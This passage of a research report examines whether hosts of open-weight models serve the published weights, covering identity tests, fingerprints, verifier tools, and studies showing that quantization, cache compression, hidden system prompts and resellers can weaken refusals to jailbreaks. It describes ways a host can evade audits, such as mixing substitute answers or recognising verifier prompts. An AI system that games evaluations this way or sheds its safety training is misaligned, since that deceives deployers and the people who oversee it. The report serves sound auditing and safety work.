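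The rank-based test sends each prompt to the host only once. The auditor takes 100 ordinary questions from real chat logs and gets one answer to each from the host and 100 answers to each from the published weights. At each position in an answer, the published model ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up mostly of the most likely tokens scores near zero.

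The auditor then finds what share of the 100 local answers scored below the host's answer. Call that share *r*. If the host runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same pile, so *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To check this over *n* questions, the auditor sorts the values from lowest to highest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r_i*)²

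where *r_i* is the *i*-th lowest value. With just two questions, evenly spread values of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.04, the lowest possible result, while 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.50. A large value means that the host's answers are consistently more or less predictable than they should be.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent between 0% and 100% of requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, average power ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for the rank-based test and from 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao's test. Both tests had little power against 8-bit copies, where no average exceeded 0.16.

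Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training. The rank-based test averaged 0.86 to 0.90, and Gao's averaged 0.75 to 0.82. An auditor can therefore use ordinary questions to detect this kind of tampering, without sending harmful ones. A customer who doesn't know what the host has put in the system prompt could use this method today, at least for models small enough to run locally.

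On live services, the rank-based test distinguished Nebius's and Novita's copies of Llama 3.2 3B from the published weights in at least 96% of trials. The older test flagged Hugging Face's copy of a Mistral model in every trial, but this was a false alarm. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. Moving Llama 3.2 3B from one Nvidia chip to another made Gao's test report a difference in 14% of trials, when chance alone should produce about 5%.

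Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic about tests that use only text. Gao's test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked for a larger model until the host mixed real and substitute answers. When one request in five went to the substitute, the test did no better than chance. A host that evaded the test this way would save money on only that fifth of its requests.

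Other text-based checks did worse. Software trained to tell models apart by their style could separate different models, but it was only about 50% accurate at telling 8-bit copies from originals, no better than guessing. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. So 8-bit copies, the hardest to detect, may perform nearly as well as the originals on this sort of task, but a knowledge test doesn't measure whether they refuse requests as reliably.

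Comparing token probabilities gives a much stronger signal, because different models' probabilities rarely match to several decimal places. But in March 2025 Amazon, Nebius and Mistral didn't provide these probabilities, and Together AI gave them only for the chosen token. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a determined host, and they place more hope in signed statements from the hardware.

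Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and Bruckner uses their biases to fingerprint them. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter for numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in four languages. Collecting all of the roughly 326,000 answers cost $34.44.

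The distance between two fingerprints is the average *Jensen–Shannon divergence* over the questions. For one question it is

JSD = ½ Σ *p_i* log₂(*p_i*/*m_i*) + ½ Σ *q_i* log₂(*q_i*/*m_i*)

where *p_i* and *q_i* are the two models' probabilities for answer *i*, and *m_i* is their average. It runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models with no answer in common. The three-answer example above would give 0.03. On a typical question, two halves of the same model's own answers differed by 0.075 through luck alone, so the method would struggle to notice such a small change.

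With the best threshold, Bruckner wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. These error rates make the method look better at checking hosts than it is. Bruckner tested true claims by comparing two halves of one collection of answers, and false claims by comparing entirely different models, so the trial didn't measure how well fingerprints detect a quantized copy. When Bruckner compared copies of the same model at different hosts, the chance that a true match looked closer than a false one fell from 97% to 88%.

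Of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A pair could exceed that threshold and still be well below 0.463, the typical distance between different models, so Bruckner's statement that these hosts differ more than two different models typically do is too strong. GPT-4, a closed model, was 0.392 apart on Azure and OpenAI's own service, both authorised sellers. The largest distance, 0.716 between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, is harder to explain, although updated weights, disclosed quantization or caching can all produce differences without any deception by the host.

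The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's fingerprint was 0.141 from that of an open-weight Qwen model, almost exactly the typical distance between two samples of one model. Fingerprints can't prove that Palmyra X5 was built on Qwen, but if it was, Writer's customers have been wrong about which company trained the refusals they rely on.

### How far apart hosts are now

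OpenRouter regularly tests many of its hosts and publishes the scores. One test is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other is from the TAU-Bench family, and in it the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, using tools to look up and change bookings. Moustafa copied the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 7 September 2026, when the list had 32 services.

| Service | Declared number format | Science questions | Airline tasks |
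|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (first-party) | Unknown | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| NextBit | 8-bit | 89.9% | 76.6% |
| Reka AI | 4-bit | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Sail Research | 4-bit | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 8-bit | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| DigitalOcean | Unknown | 75.3% | 58.4% |

Most hosts were within a few points of DeepSeek on science and five to seven points behind it on the airline tasks. Small gaps on the airline tasks mean little because OpenRouter accepts runs of as few as 45 tasks, and one such run has a standard error of about six points at these scores. Averaging runs over 32 days reduces that error. DigitalOcean's gap of 23 points is too large to dismiss as sampling error. In July, Fireworks had scored only 46%.

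The declared format didn't predict quality, since the three worst science scores came from a 4-bit host, an 8-bit host and one that declared no format. Ignoring the effort setting doesn't explain the pattern either, because GMICloud was also among the exceptions in Moustafa's effort test but scored 89.0% and 75.8%.

A host's performance can vary from model to model. On another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, DigitalOcean scored 89.6% on the science questions, while Z.ai's own service scored 87.0%. DeepInfra did well with DeepSeek's text model, but its copy of a Qwen model that reads images misread the letter K as an R and called a red square blue. Four other hosts of that Qwen model got both right. A deployer therefore has to check each combination of host, model and task.

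None of these scores measures safety. The tests contain no harmful requests, so a host could remove all of a model's refusals and still rank first, much as Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 kept its science scores. The maths scores for gpt-oss have the same limitation. Statistical tests of identity are broader because they can detect an altered model even when the tester doesn't know what changed, but they don't measure how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

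### What developers and routers check

Moonshot AI publishes a test that customers can run on any host of its Kimi models. The company introduced the first version because the performance of Kimi K2 was "inconsistent across API vendors" and customers had no easy way to check it. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for one version of the tool, explains that the test sends Moonshot's set of prompts to the host and compares which prompts lead to a tool call there and on Moonshot's own service.

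The tool summarises agreement in a figure called F1:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, *b* the number on which only the host does, and *c* the number on which only Moonshot does. Moonshot's service called a tool on 1,286 of its 4,000 prompts. If a host did so on 1,200 of the same prompts and 100 others, its F1 would be 0.93. A separate check looks at whether each call has the required structure.

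In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives scores from Moonshot's own service on reading text in images, maths and questions about pictures, so that others can compare their results. The tool also sends a host deliberately wrong settings. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a correct host should reject any temperature other than the model's fixed one, because accepting it without an error could make answers worse. The check covers temperature and four other settings but not reasoning effort, so it wouldn't have caught the fault that caused Azure's low score.

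These verifiers are most useful when the host wants to serve the model correctly, because a cheating host could download the prompts, recognise them and answer them with the real model. The verifiers also treat Moonshot's service as correct by definition, and they test tool calls and skill but not refusals. Moonshot could add harmful requests to the same tool, since it already has the method and the reference service. OpenAI also publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss hosts, which covers tool calling among other things.

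OpenRouter uses its own data to decide where requests go. In October 2025 it introduced Exacto, an option to use hand-picked endpoints for five models. According to Clark, a host had to make accurate tool calls, make them about as often as other hosts, and not be frequently blocked by customers. He cautioned that selection wasn't a judgment of a host's general quality.

Since March 2026 OpenRouter has applied an automatic version to requests that include tools. It moves hosts down the list if they are slow, make faulty tool calls or score badly on the two tests above. Oliva reports that the rate of faulty tool calls for GLM-5 fell by 88%, and that DeepSeek V3.2's airline score rose from 69% to 74%. For requests without tools, customers have to add ":exacto" to the model's name to get this sorting. OpenRouter's *Exacto Variant* explains that ":exacto" now sorts hosts and that there is no separate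 group of approved endpoints.

OpenRouter's automatic version, *Auto Exacto*, compares hosts mainly with one another. Each benchmark's baseline is the median score across all endpoints during roughly the first 21 days of testing, and a host moves down only if it scores more than two standard deviations below that. If the median were 75% and the standard deviation five points, a host could drop to 65% without penalty. Hosts tend to score lowest and vary most in a model's first weeks, and both lower the threshold. A fault that most hosts share would also not be penalized, even if the developer's own service scored much better.

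### Choosing one host and keeping it

A deployer can avoid being moved between copies by *pinning* a host, which means instructing the router to use only that one. OpenRouter lets customers list hosts in order of preference, but by default it may fall back to a host outside the list when the listed ones are unavailable. A customer who lists one host without turning off fallbacks could therefore test a model there and later get answers from a different company's copy.

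With fallbacks turned off, the app stops working when the host does. A deployer who needs better reliability could test two or three hosts and allow only those. This seems better than filtering by number format, which Moustafa tried for a month before finding that the format was a poor guide to quality.

Pinning keeps the model with one hosting company, but that company can still change its software, as Azure did in August 2025 under the same model name. That change was an improvement, but a later one might make the model worse. The deployer can check for changes without the weights by saving a sample of the host's answers and using Gao's test to compare new answers with the sample. Bruckner's questions also suit this, since a check uses 240 one-word answers and costs a few cents at most, even for expensive models. If the answers shift, the deployer should rerun its own safety tests rather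 than rely on the old results.

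## Does safety behavior differ between hosts of the same model?

There is good reason to expect safety behavior to differ between hosts. DeepSeek's own filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 86% to 4%, so the model would behave very differently on a host with such a filter than on one without it. But most comparisons of hosts leave safety out. Li and colleagues compared price, speed and the length of text that hosts accept, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared scores in maths, general knowledge and programming. The few studies that do test safety show that copies with the same name can behave differently, but not how often this happens at the hosts most people use.

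When two hosts get different results on a safety test, the cause may be the weights, the prompt, a filter or chance. Most of the studies can rule out only one or two of these.

### Four probes of deployed models

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports four small tests of deployed models. In one, endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3 behaved differently from one another. This is the most direct evidence about open-weight hosting, but it doesn't show what caused the differences. DeepSeek has published more than one version of V3, so two honest hosts could run different weights under the same short name. Either could also have compressed the model, changed the template, written a system prompt or added a filter. According to the paper, outsiders can't attribute such differences to a particular cause, because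 nothing public links the service to the evaluated model.

In another probe, behavior varied by language within a single deployment. A tester who compared one host in English with another in Chinese could therefore mistake a difference between languages for a difference between hosts.

The paper also examined "safety redirection", in which a model neither refuses nor complies. For example, a model asked for the lethal dose of a painkiller might give a crisis line number and offer to talk. Software that searches answers for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss such a response and could count it as a failure.

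The last probe ran for 30 days with settings meant to make the model give the same answer every time. These settings remove most of the randomness in choosing tokens, but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out in *Silent Updates* (2026), they don't guarantee that the provider keeps the same system in place. If the answer to a repeated question changes, the provider may have changed something. The difference may also come from rounding, because hosts process many customers' requests together and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic.

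The paper calls its probes "bounded". They are best read as proof that such differences exist, and a deployer can't use them to estimate whether the gap will be one percentage point or forty.

### How compression affects refusals

Quantization is easier to study than the other causes because a researcher can compress a model, keep the prompt the same, use no filter, and attribute any difference in behavior to compression or chance.

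In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with at most about seven billion weights. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The worst case was a Llama model with one billion weights. After compression, its refusal rate fell by 68 points but its answers scored 8 points higher for similarity to reference answers, so a host that checked only quality would have approved the compressed copy.

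Both the compression method and the number of bits mattered. Formats with five to eight bits, and one four-bit format, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points, according to the language model that judged the answers. But seven of the eleven copies made with two other popular four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, were among the nine bad cases. A customer who sees only "4-bit" on a price list can't tell which method the host used.

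Chance can't explain a fall of 68 points, but the measurement is less reliable than it looks. For one compressed Mistral model, a text search for refusal phrases and the judging model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. When Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 answers, all the bad cases remained bad.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) got much weaker results from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. They sent each version 300 harmful requests and measured the *harmful compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a system carries out.

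| Version of Qwen3-4B | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.7% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 11.0% |
| 4-bit, simpler method | 19.0% |

The AWQ copy complied less often than the original, the opposite of what Kadadekar found for several models. Even the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −2 to +10 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

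The same team found that compressing a smaller Qwen model, with 1.7 billion weights, to four bits raised its harmful compliance rate from 57% to 78%. But 42% of the compressed model's answers were repetitive nonsense, up from 3% before compression. Asked for an insult, for example, the model looped through sentences about "insinuating". A judge may mark such an answer as compliance because it isn't a refusal, even though it doesn't help anyone do harm.

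The measured rate also depends on which model judges the responses. On 426 requests from the same benchmark, the uncompressed Qwen3-4B scored 36% with a different judging model, rather than 15%. Comparing one host's rate from one study with another host's rate from a second could therefore show a 21-point gap even if both hosts served identical weights.

Most popular hosted models are much larger than these. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The report counts redirections together with refusals and also checks whether the model still answers harmless requests.

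| Version of Beam | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 4-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% |

These differences are too small to matter to most customers. But Reflection AI designed Beam with compression in mind and tested formats that it supports itself. A host that compresses another company's model with its own method can't rely on that kind of design and testing. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantization method it tested weakened safety, and that using fewer bits weakened it more. It also found that harmful samples in the calibration text, which customers almost never see, could reduce safety dramatically.

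The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than numerical precision does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on harmful medical requests, and their refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10% to 75%. No change in precision shifted any model's rate by that much. Compressing Meditron-7B to four bits cut its refusal rate from 10.2% to 7.3%, a relative drop of 28% from an already low level.

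Hosts can also compress a model's working memory and leave its weights alone. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in what engineers call the *key-value cache*. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and compressing it lets a host serve more customers on each chip. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how many refusals this destroys:

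flip rate = *C* / *R*

where *R* is the number of requests that the model refuses with an uncompressed cache, and *C* is how many of those it carries out once the cache is compressed.

In vLLM, one 8-bit cache format flipped 30.3% of a Qwen model's refusals, and a more precise 8-bit format flipped 7.1%. In tests of eleven models, no level of compression was safe for all of them. Google's Gemma 2 lost under 1% of its refusals at three bits and 92% at two. Mistral 7B lost 15% at four bits, although its ability to predict ordinary text, which engineers commonly monitor, worsened by only 3%.

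The flip rate somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts only changes from refusal to compliance. If compression turned ten refusals into compliance and ten other compliant answers into refusals, the flip rate would be positive but the overall refusal rate would be unchanged. At extreme compression, errors occur in both directions. With a two-bit cache, the model Yi-1.5-9B wrongly refused 85% of safe requests, up from 2%, and began to comply with many unsafe ones.

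A host's listing normally gives the number format of the model's weights, not of its cache, so a deployer who insists on 16-bit weights could still receive answers from a model with a compressed cache. It is unknown whether hosts of the most popular models compress the cache, and whether doing so weakens those models' refusals.

Compression seems to be a serious risk for small models at four bits or fewer, and a much smaller one for large models in formats the developer has tested. Filters probably account for more of the variation between hosts of large models. DeepSeek's filter changed R1's results far more than compression changed Beam's.

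### Safety scores at unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied *shadow APIs*, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. These services often sell in countries where the model's developer doesn't. The researchers identified 17 services, whose addresses appeared in 187 academic papers, and audited three closely.

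For the safety tests they used one public set of 100 harmful requests and 50 requests from another, and tried several known jailbreaks on each. A judging model scored every answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. These are the largest gaps they highlight:

| Model and test set | Official service | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 requests | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 at all three |
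| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 requests | 0.95 | About 0.82 at all three |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 requests | 0.02 | 0.04 at one |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 requests | 0.01 | 0.05 at one |

The GPT-5 mini scores doubled in one test and rose fivefold in the other, but each increase is equivalent to two more fully harmful answers, which could easily be chance.

The lower Gemini scores are harder to dismiss, since all three resellers showed them on both sets. The resellers don't seem to have substituted another model, because a fingerprint test identified all three copies as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the resold copies answered only about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Perhaps the resellers cut answers short or turned off the model's reasoning. A model that does this much worse on a medical exam will also tend to give poorer instructions for doing harm, so the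 lower scores may reflect reduced ability rather than better safeguards. A hidden prompt or an extra filter could also have lowered the scores.

DeepSeek-Chat was the only open-weight model in these safety tests, and its scores differed less from the official ones. But one reseller's copy had a fingerprint closest to that of Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model from Google. That copy was probably fake, yet its safety scores were fairly close to the official ones, while copies that seemed genuine got very different scores.

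Eleven of the 24 endpoints that Zhang's team checked (46%) failed the fingerprint test, compared with 3% of honest endpoints in a controlled trial. But the sample consists of sellers who hide their sources, so the result is weak evidence about established hosts, which have contracts and reputations to lose.

### One Gemini name, two routes

The largest reported gap comes from a closed model. In June 2026, an independent researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to the same Gemini model name through OpenRouter and through Google's service at the same time. Eleven language models judged the answers. By their median judgment, Gemini complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly to Google. The requests came with instructions that encouraged compliance, so neither rate measures compliance in ordinary use.

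Chance can't account for a gap of 45 points. As a check, the researcher ran two simultaneous tests through the same route, and both gave about 19%. Individual answers were much less stable than the totals. Two runs through OpenRouter three days apart both gave 57%, but 36 of the 100 decisions had changed.

Google's optional safety filter wasn't the cause either, since turning it off made almost no difference. The two routes disagreed mostly on requests about subjects such as fraud, hacking and piracy, while both refused nearly all requests about weapons and other means of killing people. A hidden system prompt would fit this pattern, and some refusals on one route cited a numbered rule that wasn't in the researcher's prompt. The routes may also use different weights, which a customer has no way to check.

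The behavior also changed over time. The compliance rate of one dated version of the model, measured five times over twelve days, was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. The overall fall is too large to be chance, though the rise from 35% to 39% could well be. Choosing a dated version therefore did not keep the model's behavior fixed.

One person ran this experiment on one model through one router, once on each date, so it can't show how common such gaps are. Google also controls Gemini's weights, so the experiment doesn't show what independent hosts do to a model they have downloaded. With an open-weight model, the researcher could also have run the published weights directly and checked which of the two routes differed from them.

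### Why small tests mislead

Safety tests often use 100 requests or so. This is enough to detect a gap like Gemini's but not the smaller gaps that are more likely between two competent hosts. To compare two harmful compliance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a tester needs roughly

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent requests per host. Here *a* is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and *b* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 8%. The part in square brackets is then 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, the squared gap is 0.0009, and *n* is about 1,060.

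| True rates at the two hosts | Requests needed per host |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | About 8,160 |
| 5% and 8% | About 1,060 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 12% and 57% | About 14 |

A difference of three percentage points is worth detecting, because a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month would give 300 more harmful answers. A test with 100 requests per host would detect that difference only about 14% of the time.

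Small tests can also show differences between hosts that aren't real. If two hosts both have a true rate of 5% for unsafe responses and a tester sends each of them 100 independent requests, one host will appear at least twice as unsafe as the other in more than a third of such comparisons. People looking for a news story or a sales pitch have an incentive to report those results.

Repeating the same requests helps less than it seems to. If a model nearly always refuses one request and nearly always answers another, ten attempts at each mostly measure the same two facts again. For *m* attempts at each request, the total number of answers is worth only

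total / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same request. At a correlation of 0.5, sending 100 requests ten times each gives 1,000 answers that are worth about 180.

Sending identical requests to both hosts makes a difference easier to detect, because the tester can ignore every request on which the hosts agree. Suppose only the first host complies on 4% of the requests, and only the second complies on another 1%. About 430 shared requests are then enough to detect the three-point gap.

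Testing many hosts further increases the number of requests needed. A tester who compares 20 faithful hosts with a reference copy at the 5% significance level should expect one false alarm. A stricter level of 0.25% per host would correct for this, but the tester would then need about 830 shared requests instead of 430.

### A better comparison

None of the studies above compares many established hosts of an open-weight model against the published weights using enough requests to detect a modest difference in safety. Such a study could start with one popular large model and one small enough for other researchers to run cheaply. For each model, the researchers would test the developer's own service, about 20 other hosts, and a reference copy on machines they control.

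The newsletter writer ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that gpt-oss-20b's results on security tests sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two combinations of chip and serving software. The researchers should therefore run the reference copy with the developer's recommended template and settings, repeat the run at least once to measure ordinary noise, and publish the whole configuration. They should also make and test altered copies, including an 8-bit version, a 4-bit version, one with a compressed cache and one with a strict system prompt. If a host's results match one of these and not the original, the researchers have a plausible cause to investigate.

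Every host would get the same 1,100 harmful requests and 1,100 harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a host that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Many of the harmless requests should resemble harmful ones, as a question about how to kill a process on a computer does. The researchers should keep some requests secret so that a host can't prepare for them, and include at least one language besides English.

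Testers also need to send each request to a named host with fallbacks turned off, and to save the raw answer, error code, declared number format and time. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems by the route that serves them, warns that testers who never check the route can't tell whether the model failed or the route refused. An empty answer or a timeout shouldn't count as a refusal, and nonsense shouldn't count as harmful compliance. Two models could score the answers with the host names hidden, and people could check a sample and every answer the models disagree on.

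A study of safety behavior run on a single day would miss changes over time. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* measured hosts in three waves and found that the cheapest acceptable host changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases after the first wave and in 2 of 18 after the second. The causes included outages, hosts joining or leaving, and changes in quality. Six rounds of testing over three months, with all hosts tested in the same hours, would give a fair idea of whether safety behavior also changes.

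The pattern of results could then narrow down the cause.

| Result at a host, compared with the reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More refusals of both harmful and harmless requests | A strict system prompt or an oversensitive filter |
| The same stock message or error code on many requests | A filter |
| Fewer refusals, and the local 4-bit copy behaves the same way | Quantization |
| Fewer refusals and more nonsense | Heavy compression or a faulty template |
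| A sudden change between two rounds | An update or a fault |

These are only clues, because a host can combine several changes. For example, a system prompt that makes the model stricter might hide damage caused by compression. The researchers should show each host its results before publication and ask what it runs. A host that had made an honest mistake could then fix it, as Azure did with its reasoning setting.

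Cost is not much of an obstacle. Sending 2,200 requests for one model to each of twenty hosts, in each of six rounds, would produce 264,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and Doubleword's price of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, those answers would cost about $580. Long reasoning might multiply that by ten, and the researchers would also have to pay for the judges and for the machines that run the reference copy.

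Getting permission may be harder. A host that watches for misuse ought to notice an account that sends over a thousand harmful requests and close it. But if the researchers ask first, the host could recognise their account and treat it differently. To avoid this, they could get permission from the host's management, keep the account name and dates secret from the staff who run the service, and send part of the test through ordinary customers' accounts with those customers' agreement.

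## Can a user connect a published safety test to the service they use?

Before they build on a host, most deployers will look for a published safety test and assume it applies, rather than send the host a thousand harmful requests themselves. The test applies only if the tested system is the one that serves their customers, and no provider that researchers have examined gives outsiders a way to confirm this.

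### What two audits of public documents found

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, the conference paper that also probed live DeepSeek endpoints, mainly audits documents from seven developers and six hosts. To pass, a provider had to publicly identify the exact version that was tested, show customers a version identifier when they called the service, and explain which changes in behavior would lead to a new test or narrow the old one's claims. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

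Suppose a safety report states that a model refused 95% of harmful requests. A shop that uses the model can't tell whether that result applies to its service unless both the report and the service identify the model version. Even when the versions match, the host could later change the model's behavior by adding a system prompt without changing the version name.

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a more detailed audit. They asked 29 questions about nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. On average, the companies earned 44% of the available points.

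| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented identifier fixed to one version | 5 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the versions that general names now point to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
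| A safety report that names the fixed identifier tested | 1 |
| A way to trace an answer to a safety test of the version that gave it | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't identify which of these versions produced its results. Anthropic came closest to letting users connect its tests to the service they use, because it names the fixed version it tested. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

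The zero in the last row partly reflects a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall define this item in two ways. The looser definition requires that an outsider can match the version named in a response to a particular safety report, which a company could make possible by printing the same identifier in both. The stricter definition requires that an outsider can verify that the weights, system prompt and filters now running are the ones the company tested. No document can prove this, because the version name in a response is only the provider's claim.

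One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author then checked it against the evidence. At least one score looks odd. DeepSeek got no credit for publishing numerical safety results, although its R1 paper gives rates of unsafe answers with and without the company's filter. The score may be based only on DeepSeek's newer models.

Abraham and Bucknall asked whether seven hosts met four other criteria: revealing the model version, disclosing details such as number format, using identifiers that never change, and keeping records of past deployments. Six met three of the four, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the number format of each model. It listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as 4-bit, while Groq served the same weights without stating a format.

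None of the four questions covers whether a host has tested the safety of its own copy, so a host could get full marks without sending it a single harmful request. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that this kind of testing is rare for compressed models, which usually inherit the safety evaluation of the full-precision version.

Outsiders who test a hosted model themselves may break the provider's terms of service. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses about competing products, and Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance. Without one, the large comparison of hosts proposed earlier would need permission from companies that might perform poorly in it.

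### How Composer 2 lost its origin

Both audits start from a named model, but some companies don't disclose which model their product is built on. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2 as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn identified the underlying model within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that lets someone read requests as they leave their own computer. One field gave the model's name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", where "k2p5" is K2.5 and "rl" is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Fynn remarked that Cursor could at least have renamed the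 model. If it had, the request probably wouldn't have shown which model Composer 2 was built on.

Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that not mentioning the base model had been a mistake. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with the host Fireworks AI, so only the customers didn't know which base model they were using.

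Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains why Cursor chose it. The team compared possible base models on how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. The team also considered how efficiently it could run them. These criteria suit a coding tool, but none of them measures refusals or political slant. Cursor's page for the next version, Composer 2.5, states that Cursor built it on the same model.

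A safety test of Kimi K2.5 would still be weak evidence about Composer 2. About three-quarters of the computing behind the product went into Cursor's own training, according to a company executive, and further training on code can change how a model responds on other subjects. Knowing the model's origin mainly helps a tester decide what to look for. An earlier Kimi model repeated Chinese government talking points mainly when answering in Chinese, so someone testing Composer 2 might start with questions in Chinese.

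### What Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress

Anysphere was one of three companies in the investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. In their report of 20 November 2026, the chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the other two companies told the investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

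DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so this use would not appear in the developers' sales figures. The findings show that Chinese models have spread into familiar American services, often several at a time, but not that those services gave unsafe or slanted answers.

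### Fixed names and published hashes

The easiest remedy is a model name that always refers to the same version. DeepSeek's service kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months, and Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. A deployer who tested either service under one of those names could later get a different model without changing any code.

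With fixed identifiers, the provider gives each version its own name, never reuses it, and includes it in the safety report and in every response. When the provider retires a version, requests for the old name fail and the deployer has to choose a replacement. This can take an app offline, but the deployer will notice the change.

A fixed name usually covers only the model's weights. In the Gemini experiment described earlier, behavior changed even under a dated version name. Some refusals also cited an unexplained rule, and *The name is not the model* adds that a customer can't tell whether the model made it up or a hidden layer of the service supplied it.

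For open-weight models, a provider can go further and publish a *hash* of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is always 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can print the hash beside its safety results, and anyone who downloads the weights can check that they have the tested file. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model because they never get the file.

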